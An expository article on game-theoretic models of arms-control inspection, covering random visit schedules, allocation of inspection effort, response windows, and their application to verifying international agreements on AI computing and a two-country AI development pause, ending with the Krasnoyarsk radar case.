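Avenhaus and Krieger credit Höpfinger with extending the solution in 1971 to gains and penalties of different sizes. The extended solution multiplies each term C(n, i) in the sum S by (b/d) to the power m − i, and the inspectee's expected payoff is d × C(n−1, m)/S(n, m). The next table applies this formula to 12 monthly periods with d = 1 and compares the result with the inspectee's payoff if it cannot see the visits. The inspectee's payoff for complying all year is 0.

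| Visits in the year | b = 1, visits seen | b = 1, visits hidden | b = 4, visits seen | b = 4, visits hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |

Hidden visits deter violations once the share of months inspected reaches d/(b + d), as in the simplest game. If the inspectee can see the visits, it always expects to gain something when there are fewer visits than months, and Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that no inspection strategy deters it completely. This gives some advantage to methods that the inspectee cannot watch. For instance, an inspector that receives a year of sealed records from a data centre need not reveal which months it has examined.

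Von Stengel notes that an inspector with a single visit should make the first n − 1 periods equally likely, and the last more likely if violators face a penalty. With a gain d from an undetected violation and a penalty b for a detected one, the last period should be (b + d)/d times as likely as each of the others. An inspectee caught in an earlier period misses the gain d and pays the penalty b. By the last period, it knows whether the visit is still to come, and if so it complies and only forgoes d. The last period therefore needs a higher inspection probability to be no more attractive for a violation than the others. With 12 months, d = 1 and b = 4, the inspector should choose December with probability 5/16 and every other month with probability 1/16.

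All this assumes that an inspection never misses a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger also solve the two-period game for inspections that can miss one. If a visit's detection probability is below d/(b + d), the inspectee will violate even when it knows a visit is coming, so saving the inspection for period 2 no longer ensures compliance. The inspector then does best to choose between the two periods at random, with equal probability.

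### When the inspectee can violate more than once

Dresher solved two versions of the game, one with a single violation and one in which the inspectee violates as often as it can. Von Stengel covers the cases in between and lets each violation bring a different reward. An operator stealing nuclear material might value the last theft most, because it completes the amount needed for a bomb. The game ends at the first detected violation, but the inspectee keeps its gains from earlier ones.

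A recursion of this kind normally assumes that both players know everything that has happened so far, but an inspector rarely knows whether a violation took place while it was away. Von Stengel's main result is that the inspector doesn't need to know, because the best inspection probability depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. With three periods, one inspection and d = b = 1, the inspector should inspect in the first period 25% of the time whether the inspectee plans one violation or two. A second planned violation does raise the inspector's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.75, and the inspectee's probability of violating in the first period from 25% to 42%.

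Von Stengel proves that the result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. Many treaties would not meet this condition. Suppose the first theft is worth 1, the second is worth 4 and the penalty for either is 4. When two periods and one inspection remain, the inspector should inspect at once with probability 1/6 if the operator has not yet committed the first theft, and 1/3 if it has. An inspector that does not know whether the first theft has happened cannot tell which probability to use.

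It also matters that detection stops the violator. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* describes a polluter with truckloads of toxic waste, who can dump one load a day in the river or pay for legal disposal. An inspector can watch the river on only a few days, and the polluter pays a fine each time it is caught but can dump again the next day. Suppose there are 20 loads, 20 days and one inspection, and legal disposal of a load costs half as much as the fine. The inspector should then inspect on the first day with probability 1/2. Dumping today doesn't affect what the polluter can do tomorrow, so each day resembles the simplest inspection game until the inspection is used. The polluter expects to pay about one fine in total, compared with the equivalent of ten for disposing of every load legally. A treaty inspector with so few visits would have to rely on detection leading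 to much closer supervision, as von Stengel's model assumes it does.

### Announcing a random schedule

In a single period, an inspector that commits to the equilibrium inspection rate can prevent every violation. Maschler applied the same idea to Dresher's game of many periods with at most one violation, and von Stengel extended it to several violations. The inspector announces the probability of an inspection for every combination of remaining periods and remaining inspections, then decides at random in each period according to that probability. The probabilities are the same as in the game without an announcement, but the inspectee now complies until the inspections run out and then violates.

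In an example with three visits in 12 months, d = 1 and b = 4, the inspector loses 2 from a violation it catches and 12 from one it misses. The announcement cuts its expected loss from 9.5 to 2.7. A violation still occurs if the last visit comes before the final month, which has a 22% chance of happening.

That chance would be much higher if the inspector chose every set of three months with equal probability, because the last visit would then come before December 75% of the time. The best schedule saves visits for later by starting with an inspection probability of 15.5% instead of 25%. An inspector that wants to find violations early has a reason to visit sooner, but early detection has no extra value in this model.

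A random schedule avoids the weakness of published dates but becomes predictable once the inspection budget runs out. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device. With the same payoffs, a 20% chance of a visit each month is enough to deter violations throughout the year, because past visits cannot be used to predict future ones. This averages 2.4 visits a year, fewer than the fixed budget of three, which leaves a 22% chance of a violation.

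However, the lottery will call for four or more visits in about 21% of years. An inspectorate could pay for the extra visits with money left over from years with fewer visits. If it refused to exceed three visits a year, the inspectee could again count them and know after the third that no more would come that year.

### Dividing effort between two states

The resources an inspector needs to cover two states depend on the *detection function*, which gives the probability of catching a violation at each level of effort. Avenhaus and Kilgour analysed this problem with the IAEA in mind in *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort* (2004). They assumed that inspections can miss violations and that more effort always increases the chance of detection.

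If the function is concave, so that each extra day of inspection adds less than the one before, the inspector should divide its effort between the states in fixed shares. Random checks of many items often work like this, because the longer the inspector has been looking, the more likely it is to have found the violation already. If the function is convex, so that each extra day adds more than the last, the inspector should pick one state at random and put all its effort there. This could happen if the inspector has to assemble most of the records before an inconsistency shows.

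For example, suppose both states have d = 1 and b = 4, so that deterring each one requires a detection probability of 20% if there are no false alarms. In the concave case below, each day of inspection has an independent 10% chance of finding a violation. In the convex case, n days of inspection have a detection probability of n²/100, for n up to ten.

| Detection probability after x days | Total days needed if split equally | Total days needed if spent on one state at random |
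|---|---|---|
| Concave: 1 − 0.9^x | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Convex: (x/10)² | 8.9 | 6.3 |

When the inspector concentrates its effort on one of two states, each state faces a 50% chance of inspection, so the inspection must have a 40% chance of detecting a violation to keep the overall chance at 20%. In the convex case, this inspection takes 6.3 days, while inspecting both states with a 20% detection probability would take almost 4.5 days each, or almost 9 days in total. Concentrating effort works only if the inspector keeps its choice of state secret.

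Avenhaus and Kilgour warn that rules set in advance for distributing inspection effort can waste a lot of it. Suppose the second state has a gain of 4 and a penalty of 1, so that deterring it requires a detection probability of 80%. With the concave function, the inspector needs 2.1 days for the first state and 15.3 for the second, or 17.4 in total. A rule of equal treatment would require 15.3 days in each state, or 30.6 in total.

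However, unequal treatment is hard to defend politically because the inspectorate must say which states it considers more tempted to cheat. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) looks for a formal basis for dividing these resources among any number of states, on the grounds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty originally stressed objectivity.

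### One violator with several sites

A single inspectee that controls all the sites can choose the one where it gains most from a violation. Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, studied an inspectee that can carry out at most one violation and an inspector that divides a fixed resource among the sites. If the resource is the expected number of infallible inspections per period, each site needs an inspection probability of d/(b + d), calculated with its own gain and penalty. The inspector's resources must cover the sum of these probabilities, even though there can be only one violation, because the inspectee could gain by violating at any site left below its requirement.

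Suppose an operator could gain 4 at site A, 3 at site B and 1 at site C, and that the gain and the penalty add up to 10 at each. Deterring violations at all three sites requires inspection probabilities of 40%, 30% and 10%, or 0.8 inspections per period. If the inspector can carry out only 0.3, the equilibrium is to inspect A with probability 20% and B with probability 10%. A violation at either site is then worth 2 to the operator. The inspector leaves C uninspected because a violation there would bring only 1.

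Deutsch and colleagues found that additional resources can leave the inspector worse off, which they compare to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. In the example, let the inspector lose 12 from a missed violation and 2 from a caught one at any site. With 0.49 inspections per period, the operator violates at A or B with equal probability, and the inspector's expected loss is 9.55. With 0.51, A and B are guarded well enough that C becomes attractive too. The operator then chooses each site a third of the time, and because the inspector rarely visits C, the inspector's expected loss rises to 10.3. The loss falls to zero once there are more than 0.8 inspections per period.

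This happens because the two sides choose simultaneously. An inspector that could commit to its allocation would never be worse off with a larger budget, since it could announce the old allocation and leave the extra money unspent.

### Whether a regime is only as good as its weakest part

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies similar reasoning to large-scale computing. It divides verification into four subgoals: establishing that declared work is what the operator claims, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that no large data centres are hidden. A violator has to defeat only one of these checks, and will choose the weakest if it wants to minimise the risk of detection. The whole regime is therefore about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest check is.

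Extra methods help only if they apply to the route the violator takes. Two independent methods that each catch 50% of hidden data centres together catch 75%, but neither makes it harder to misuse a known data centre. The paper therefore proposes complete layers of verification, each with a method for each of the four subgoals, so that a second layer strengthens all of them.

Suppose an operator can carry out forbidden training either in a known data centre, disguised as inference, or in a hidden one. The inspector detects hidden data centres 60% of the time. With d = 4, b = 1 and no false alarms, deterrence requires a detection probability of 80% on both routes. The table shows the effect of improving the inspector's workload classifier, which works only in known data centres.

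| Detection in known data centres | Operator's payoff there | Operator's payoff from a hidden data centre | Route chosen | Actual detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1 | known | 30% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | known | 50% |
| 95% | −0.75 | 1 | hidden | 60% |

Improving the classifier from 30% to 95% raises the chance of catching the operator only to 60%, because once the classifier passes 60%, the operator moves the training to a hidden data centre. The operator still violates, and the inspector would do better to spend the money on finding hidden data centres.

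The paper allows for practical considerations that lead a violator to take a riskier route, such as the cost of the alternative. Suppose a hidden data centre costs the operator an extra 2, whether or not the inspector finds it. A violation there is worth 2 if it succeeds and −3 if it fails, or −1 on average at 60% detection. The operator would rather comply than build one, even though hidden data centres remain the weakest part of the regime. In this case, improving the classifier from 60% to 80% moves the operator from violation to compliance. Export controls on chips could have a similar effect if they made hidden data centres more expensive.

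The other exception is when small violations of several kinds add up to a large one. Suppose an agreement forbids undeclared training above 1,000 units of computing, and the inspector applies that limit separately to known and hidden data centres. An operator could use 600 units in each, or 1,200 in total, without exceeding either limit. The paper's remedy is to lower the limit for each part, for example to half of the overall limit. Any total above 1,000 units would then exceed the 500-unit limit in at least one of the two kinds of data centre.

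Splitting a violation into smaller ones can raise or lower the operator's risk of detection. If the inspector catches a full-sized violation 50% of the time and each half-sized one 20% of the time, independently, splitting reduces the risk to 36%. If the inspector catches each half 35% of the time, the risk rises to 58%. An inspector therefore has to know how well each of its methods detects both full-sized and smaller violations, and whether those methods tend to fail together.

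## Detecting a violation early enough to respond

An inspector may discover a secret weapons programme only after the state has assembled a bomb, or a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it elsewhere. In both cases the inspector catches the violator too late to prevent the violation. The deterrence condition counts an alarm on the last day the same as an alarm on the first. Where timing matters, the relevant detection probability is the chance of an alarm within the *response window*, the time after a violation starts in which detection still allows an effective response.

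The window for detection is shorter than the violation itself, because responding takes time. If a forbidden training run takes six months and governments need two months to stop it, they have to learn of it within the first four.

For nuclear material, the IAEA uses a *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. It ranges from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. Avenhaus and Krieger note that the agency's stated objective has two aims, "timely detection" and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". An inspector fails at timely detection if it misses a deadline, whereas early detection has no deadline, but every day of delay makes the outcome worse.

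### The average time to an alarm

Avenhaus and Okada modelled early detection in a game with no fixed end, in which the inspector keeps testing until it raises an alarm. A violator loses b × exp(−νt) if the alarm comes after t months, so the loss shrinks the longer the violation lasts. A compliant party loses f × exp(−λt) from a false alarm after t months.

If ν and λ are small, straight lines approximate these losses, and only the mean time to an alarm matters. Statisticians call this mean the *average run length*. Write L₀ for its value when the inspectee complies and L₁ for its value when the inspectee violates. The inspectee complies when

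b(1 − νL₁) ≥ f(1 − λL₀).

The inspector wants L₀ to be long and L₁ to be short. For any given L₀, the inspector should choose the test with the shortest L₁ against the violator's best plan, just as it earlier chose the test with the smallest β for a given α. Avenhaus and Okada note that statisticians already judge sequential tests this way.

In the simplest case, the inspector runs an independent test every month. L₀ is then 1 divided by the monthly false-alarm probability, and L₁ is 1 divided by the monthly detection probability. The figures in the table are for a violation that shifts every monthly reading by two standard deviations.

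| Monthly false-alarm probability | Mean time to a false alarm | Monthly detection probability | Mean time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | 64% | 1.6 months |
| 1% | 100 months | 37% | 2.7 months |
| 0.1% | 1,000 months | 14% | 7.3 months |

Suppose that b = 1 and ν = 0.1, so the penalty falls by about 10% a month. Suppose also that the loss from a false alarm is 0.5 whenever it occurs. The condition then requires L₁ to be at most five months. An inspector can achieve this with a monthly false-alarm probability of 0.22%, or one false alarm in about 37 years.

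The linear approximation is crude in this example. Without it, an L₁ of 9.5 months would be short enough, because the penalty under exponential losses falls more slowly than the approximation implies. An inspector who used the approximation would accept more false alarms than necessary.

Average run length is also a poor guide when there is a deadline. Suppose one test has a one-in-three chance of catching a violation each month, and another always needs three months of data. Both take three months on average, but if the response window is two months, the first test catches 56% of violations in time and the second catches none.

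### Inspections with a deadline

Avenhaus and Krieger's book also contains models of timely inspection with both kinds of error. The models divide the year into periods as long as the response window, and the inspector can visit at the end of some of them. A visit can catch a violation in time only if it comes at the end of the period in which the violation began. The operator decides at the start of the year whether and when to violate, and does not react to the visits.

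In the smallest version there are two periods and one visit. Here α and β refer to a single visit, and q is the probability that the visit comes at the end of period 1. Let A = (b + d)(1−β), the amount by which a timely visit lowers a violator's expected payoff. The operator's expected payoffs are:

- d − Aq for violating in period 1
- d − A(1−q) − fαq for violating in period 2
- −fα for complying

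An operator that waits until period 2 may face a false alarm first, which makes the later violation slightly less attractive. The inspector should therefore visit a little more often at the end of period 1. The two violations are equally attractive when q = A/(2A − fα), and the operator complies if

d ≤ (A − fα)²/(2A − fα).

With d = 1, b = 4, f = 1 and α = 5%, each visit must detect at least 41.5% of violations. That is about twice the 21% found earlier for the same payoffs, because each visit covers only one of the two periods.

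With k visits in L periods and no false alarms, the operator complies if

(1−β)k/L ≥ d/(b + d).

This is the deterrence condition again, with the probability of timely detection on the left. Avenhaus and Krieger apply it to a night watchman. A shift lasts 12 hours and a burglary takes a quarter of an hour, so L = 48. If the penalty is three times the gain and the watchman never misses a burglar, he needs to make 12 rounds, or one an hour.

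False alarms can greatly increase the number of visits needed when the response window is short. The next table uses the same payoffs, with an 80% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm probability per visit. Avenhaus and Krieger solved the game under two assumptions. Under the first, a violation ends the game after one period, so the violator faces no more false alarms. Under the second, false alarms can continue after a violation.

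| Response window | Visits a year with no false alarms | With false alarms that stop after a violation | With false alarms that can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| One week | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| One day | 92 | no number is enough | 93 |

If the window is one day and the inspector makes 92 visits, a compliant operator expects to lose 4.6 from false alarms over the year. An operator that violates on the first day expects to lose at most 3 if false alarms stop after the violation, so it prefers to violate. Fewer visits would cause fewer false alarms but leave too many days unchecked. If the false-alarm probability is reduced to 0.1%, 96 visits are enough to deter a violation.

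Avenhaus and Krieger think false alarms usually stop after a violation. This seems less plausible if a caught violator remains under inspection. In that case, the last column of the table is a better guide.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, considered a violator whose gain grows with every day it escapes detection. There are two unannounced visits in a year, and a stocktaking at the end of the year always reveals a violation. If d is now the gain from a full year undetected, the operator complies when

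b ≥ [d + fα(3−β)]/(3 − 2β).

With perfect tests, b must be at least a third of d, because the two visits divide the year into thirds, so no violation can last longer than four months. If each visit misses half of violations and fα is a tenth of d, b must be at least 62.5% of d.

The paper concludes that inspectors may ignore false alarms when planning, because fα is usually very small compared with d. In its own example, however, the best visits move from three and six months without false alarms to about two and four and a half months when fα is a tenth of d. Ignoring false alarms is even less safe when the response window is short, as the figures for weekly and daily windows show.

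### A two-country pause in AI development

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea of a response window to an agreement between two rival countries to pause research that would make their AI systems more capable. One country is six months ahead of the other, and both continue research on safety. Either could secretly resume the paused research, which Gan calls a breakout.

The model is meant to test proposals such as Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan takes the idea that response time matters from nuclear arms control. A 1989 US government assessment of the START treaty on strategic weapons treated collecting evidence, judging the significance of cheating, and having timely countermeasures as separate tasks.

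The table shows the payoffs in Gan's example before the cost of monitoring.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan derives these figures from assumptions about survival and power. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the outcome is worth another 4, split equally unless only one advances. The probability of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual pausing is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

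Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so they race and each get a payoff of 1.0. To avoid this, the leader proposes a monitoring rate m, the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce if one country were cheating. If the follower agrees, each country pays 27m in advance and then decides in secret whether to pause.

Findings arrive at random and are always true. The chance that none arrives within a response window of w months is e^(−mw), so the detection probability is

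1 − e^(−mw).

If a finding arrives in time, the other country restarts its own development and both get the race payoff of 1.0. If not, the cheating country gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

A country therefore prefers to pause when

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)),

which requires a detection probability of at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. This is the deterrence condition with α = 0. Compared with complying, an undetected violator gains d = 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and a caught one loses b = 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so d/(b + d) = 0.7/2.2.

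In terms of the monitoring rate, the lower bound is

m ≥ ln[(b + d)/b]/w = 0.383/w.

The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so m must be at least 0.0319 findings a month. The mean time to a finding is then about 31 months, far longer than the window. Monitoring this slow can still deter because a 32% chance of losing 1.5 outweighs a 68% chance of gaining 0.7.

There is also an upper bound, because neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. That gain is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so

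m ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556.

The agreement is possible only if the lower bound on the detection probability is no higher than the upper bound. At the start, the bounds are 32% and 49%, so the countries can choose any probability in that range. They prefer the minimum, which reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64. Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed in the model, because racing is still an equilibrium if each country expects the other to race.

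### Deterrence without assurance

At the minimum monitoring rate, an attempted breakout would succeed 68% of the time. In the model, neither country attempts one, so this is not the probability that the agreement fails. But a 68% success rate would be unacceptable to a government that wants *assurance*, meaning a low probability that an attempted violation goes undetected.

To keep the probability of missing a breakout below β, the countries need

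m ≥ ln(1/β)/w.

The next table compares the two aims for a 12-month window.

| Aim | Detection within the window | Findings per month | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 32% | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| The most both countries will pay for | 49% | 0.056 | 1.50 |
| Assurance at 90% | 90% | 0.192 | 5.18 |
| Assurance at 99% | 99% | 0.384 | 10.36 |

Achieving 90% assurance requires six times as much monitoring as deterrence and costs more than three times what either country gains from the agreement. The countries would pay for it only if the price of monitoring fell from 27 to below 8 per unit.

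Deterrence can work with a lower chance of detection because it relies on knowing what the other side wants. If a successful breakout were worth 3.7 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a 44% chance of detection. An inspector with only a 32% chance would then face a breakout that would probably succeed. With a 90% chance, cheating would not be worthwhile unless the gain from a breakout exceeded 13.5, almost 20 times Gan's figure.

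A high probability of detection does not guarantee safety either, because in this model the other country responds to a detected violation by resuming the race. Detection protects that country's strategic position, but both countries again face a 40% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan measures the follower's response window as the time it would take to catch up with a leader that has stopped, minus any time the leader needs to restart. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, twice the original six-month lag. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but these run out as the gap closes, so it has to rely on its own slower research for the rest.

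While both countries comply, the gap in capability stays the same, but both continue to install chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore begins with more computing power and catches up sooner. Detecting a breakout ten months after it starts would be early enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year into the pause.

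The table shows how the window changes during the pause. The third column shows what would happen if the countries kept the monitoring rate at its initial minimum, and the last two show the effect of raising it enough to maintain deterrence.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Detection at the initial rate | Rate needed for deterrence | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 32% | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
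| 6 | 10.3 months | 28% | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 24% | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 20% | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 17% | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24, the agreement is worth less than a race, which is worth 1.0. The lower and upper bounds on m meet at month 18.9, when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months long. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but the countries would not choose to use it.

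The last date for cooperation is very sensitive to the price of monitoring and to how quickly a country can respond. Gan finds the following dates for a planned pause of 36 months.

| Cost per unit of monitoring | No delay in restarting | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | month 31.8 | month 30.6 | month 25.4 |
| 27 | month 18.9 | month 14.8 | month 10.9 |
| 54 | never possible | never possible | never possible |

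At the middle price, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months, because the window shrinks by only about a quarter of a month for every month of the pause. The date of 31.8 months is instead when the model stops applying, because from then on the pause would end as planned before a secret programme could catch up.

Cooperation also ends sooner when computing power grows faster. If computing power doubles every three months, cooperation lasts until month 10.9. A treaty could extend cooperation by requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research. In Gan's illustration, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating to about 2.6. Cheating then gains less and getting caught loses more, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

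### How much depends on the assumptions

The 18.9-month figure comes from a single preprint, and Gan presents it as a consequence of chosen inputs, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The technical inputs come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Halving the window doubles the required monitoring rate whatever the payoffs are, so that relation is more general than the figure.

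The payoffs also determine whether a country would respond to a finding. In the example, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible. But the example assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, while the scenario behind the technical inputs puts it at 80%. With that risk and the other values unchanged, a race is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. Waiting is worth more than that as long as it leaves any chance of survival, so the other country would not restart, and no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout.

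Gan reran the game with the scenario's own risks. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where full-speed development by one country has a 25% risk of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain less from cooperating. At the original monitoring price, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

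The model leaves out false findings, which would make cooperation harder. If a false finding restarts the race, an innocent country loses as much as a guilty one, so f = b = 1.5. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a false finding about the follower ends the pause even though both countries comply. The required detection probability rises from 32% to 39%, and the gain available to pay for monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.35. With Gan's other figures, cooperation would then end at about month 8 instead of month 18.9. A follow-up inspection could clear an innocent country before anyone restarted the race, but would use up part of the response window. If the inspection took a month and was always correct, cooperation would end at month 14.8.

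Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the technical part of the model, however, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the leader only temporarily. The leader restarts when the pause ends and still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower can use it before the leader recovers.

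The monitoring cost covers only resources, not the security risk of letting a rival inspect data centres. That risk could make governments refuse an agreement they could easily afford. The game also has only one round of decisions. Repeated rounds could help, since each country would risk losing future cooperation, but Gan does not model them.

The leader could cheat too, and Gan holds the time available to respond constant at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as computing power grows, and a breakout by the leader is decisive after the equivalent of 12 months' progress at full speed, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

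Rivals closer in computing power start with less time to respond to a violation. A follower still six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original price of monitoring the two countries could not start an agreement. At half that price they could, because the shortest workable window would fall to 3.45 months.

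## Penalties after detection and how people respond to them

In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, a country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own research. This threat is credible only if restarting is better for the country than waiting. The deterrence condition leaves out this decision by treating the loss b as a fixed number, although an alarm does not harm a violator until somebody acts on it.

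Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation researcher who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. The debate about a nuclear test ban was then mostly about how to detect secret tests. Iklé argued that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a country that thinks it can prevent, evade or put up with the response, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

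### Whether a response follows

Suppose the injured side responds to a detected violation with probability R, and its response leaves the violator worse off than complying by an amount h. If there is no response, the violator keeps its gain d. The average loss from getting caught is then

b = Rh − (1−R)d,

and without false alarms the deterrence condition becomes

(1−β)R ≥ d/(h + d).

With d = 1 and h = 4, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response must be at least 20% to deter a violation. If a response is certain, a 20% chance of detection is enough. If governments respond half the time, the inspector needs a 40% chance of detection, and if they respond less than a fifth of the time, even perfect detection does not deter.

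The size of h depends on the kind of response. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished four consequences of a detected violation: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty, and measures that go beyond restoration. He expected world opinion to have little effect because people forget quickly. He also thought that economic and political sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would probably fail without military backing.

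Iklé considered restoration a weak deterrent too, because the violator either gets ahead or ends up level. b is then close to zero, but only if the violator would be about as well off without the treaty. In Gan's example, the response to cheating is also only a return to the race, but b is 1.5 because both countries find the race much worse than the pause.

Measures that go beyond restoration deter more strongly but are harder to carry out. The injured country has to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice". It may also have other policies towards the violator that seem more important than punishing a past violation. The violator can encourage doubts about whether to punish it and exploit the weaknesses of the international organisations that are supposed to judge it.

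Roberts found that some of this had changed by 2001. Treaties had acquired their own bodies for handling disputes, and the United Nations Security Council had become the last resort for serious cases. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions had played an important part in changing North Korean leaders' decisions about their nuclear programme.

However, in a treaty with many members, unlike Iklé's test ban between rival powers, cheating by one member may threaten only a few of the others. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Governments that would rather not act can also dispute the evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in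 Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and this made later American accusations less credible.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Doubts about the evidence do not explain what happened after the United States discovered a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, required radars of this type to face outwards from Soviet territory. This one faced inwards, and American analysts feared that it could direct interceptors as part of a nationwide defence.

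The radar had been under construction for several years when an American spy satellite first detected it in July 1983, according to *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* in the Los Angeles Times. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press article in the CIA's files, the United States raised the matter with the Soviet Union that year, and a 1985 government report on Soviet violations discussed it. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

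Soviet officials knew that the American complaint was correct. One of them, Vitaly Katayev, acknowledged in an internal note of December 1986, since published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty. Prominent American supporters of arms control publicly agreed, including Paul Warnke, McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan and Robert McNamara, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019). The two countries still signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, while the radar was standing. Iklé had predicted that an injured party might put such policies ahead of responding to a violation.

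In July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. An internal paper in George Washington University's collection describes a ten-year version of this deal as a last resort.

The United States did not accept. After a review of the treaty in August 1988, it complained in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988) that the Soviet Union would correct its violations only if the United States met "unacceptable demands". It also declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, and threatened to call the radar a "material breach", according to *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* in the Los Angeles Times. A material breach would have given the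 United States legal grounds for leaving the treaty.

The Soviet Union stopped construction that October, and in September 1989 President Gorbachev promised to remove the radar without conditions. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation on 23 October 1989, more than six years after the satellite found the radar. He called it a blunder that had endangered the ABM Treaty and made Washington wary of further agreements, according to *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Dismantling began only around May 1990, according to *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

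Apart from the wasted cost of the radar, the main penalty was the threat of losing a treaty on strategic weapons. The severity of that threat depended on how much the Soviet leadership wanted such a treaty, and Gorbachev wanted one badly. The officials who approved the radar in the 1970s could hardly have foreseen this, so they may have based their decision on a much smaller b than their successors faced. If the United States had accepted the offer of July 1988, b might even have been negative, because the Soviet Union would have ended its violation in return for a promise it could not have received by complying from the start.

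The delay also reduced the penalty. If a government discounts a loss by 10% for each year of delay, a penalty six years away counts for 53% of its full size. With d = 1 and b = 4, this raises the required detection probability from 20% to 32%.

Better detection would have done little to prevent this violation, since a satellite was almost certain to find a building of that size eventually. If Soviet planners realised this, their decision fits the model only if they expected to lose little or nothing when caught. They may also have expected others to believe the story about tracking space objects, or never have weighed the gain from violating against the loss from being caught. Arms Control Wonk reports that Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money.

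This case shows that near-certain detection does not guarantee compliance or a prompt penalty. A single case is not enough to estimate how often governments fail to respond, or to separate the effect of American pressure from that of a new leadership that wanted better relations anyway.

### The security cost of being inspected

Inspections can also harm a party that complies. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this harm is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. The inspecting state needs enough access to rule out cheating, but too much access gives it a military advantage.

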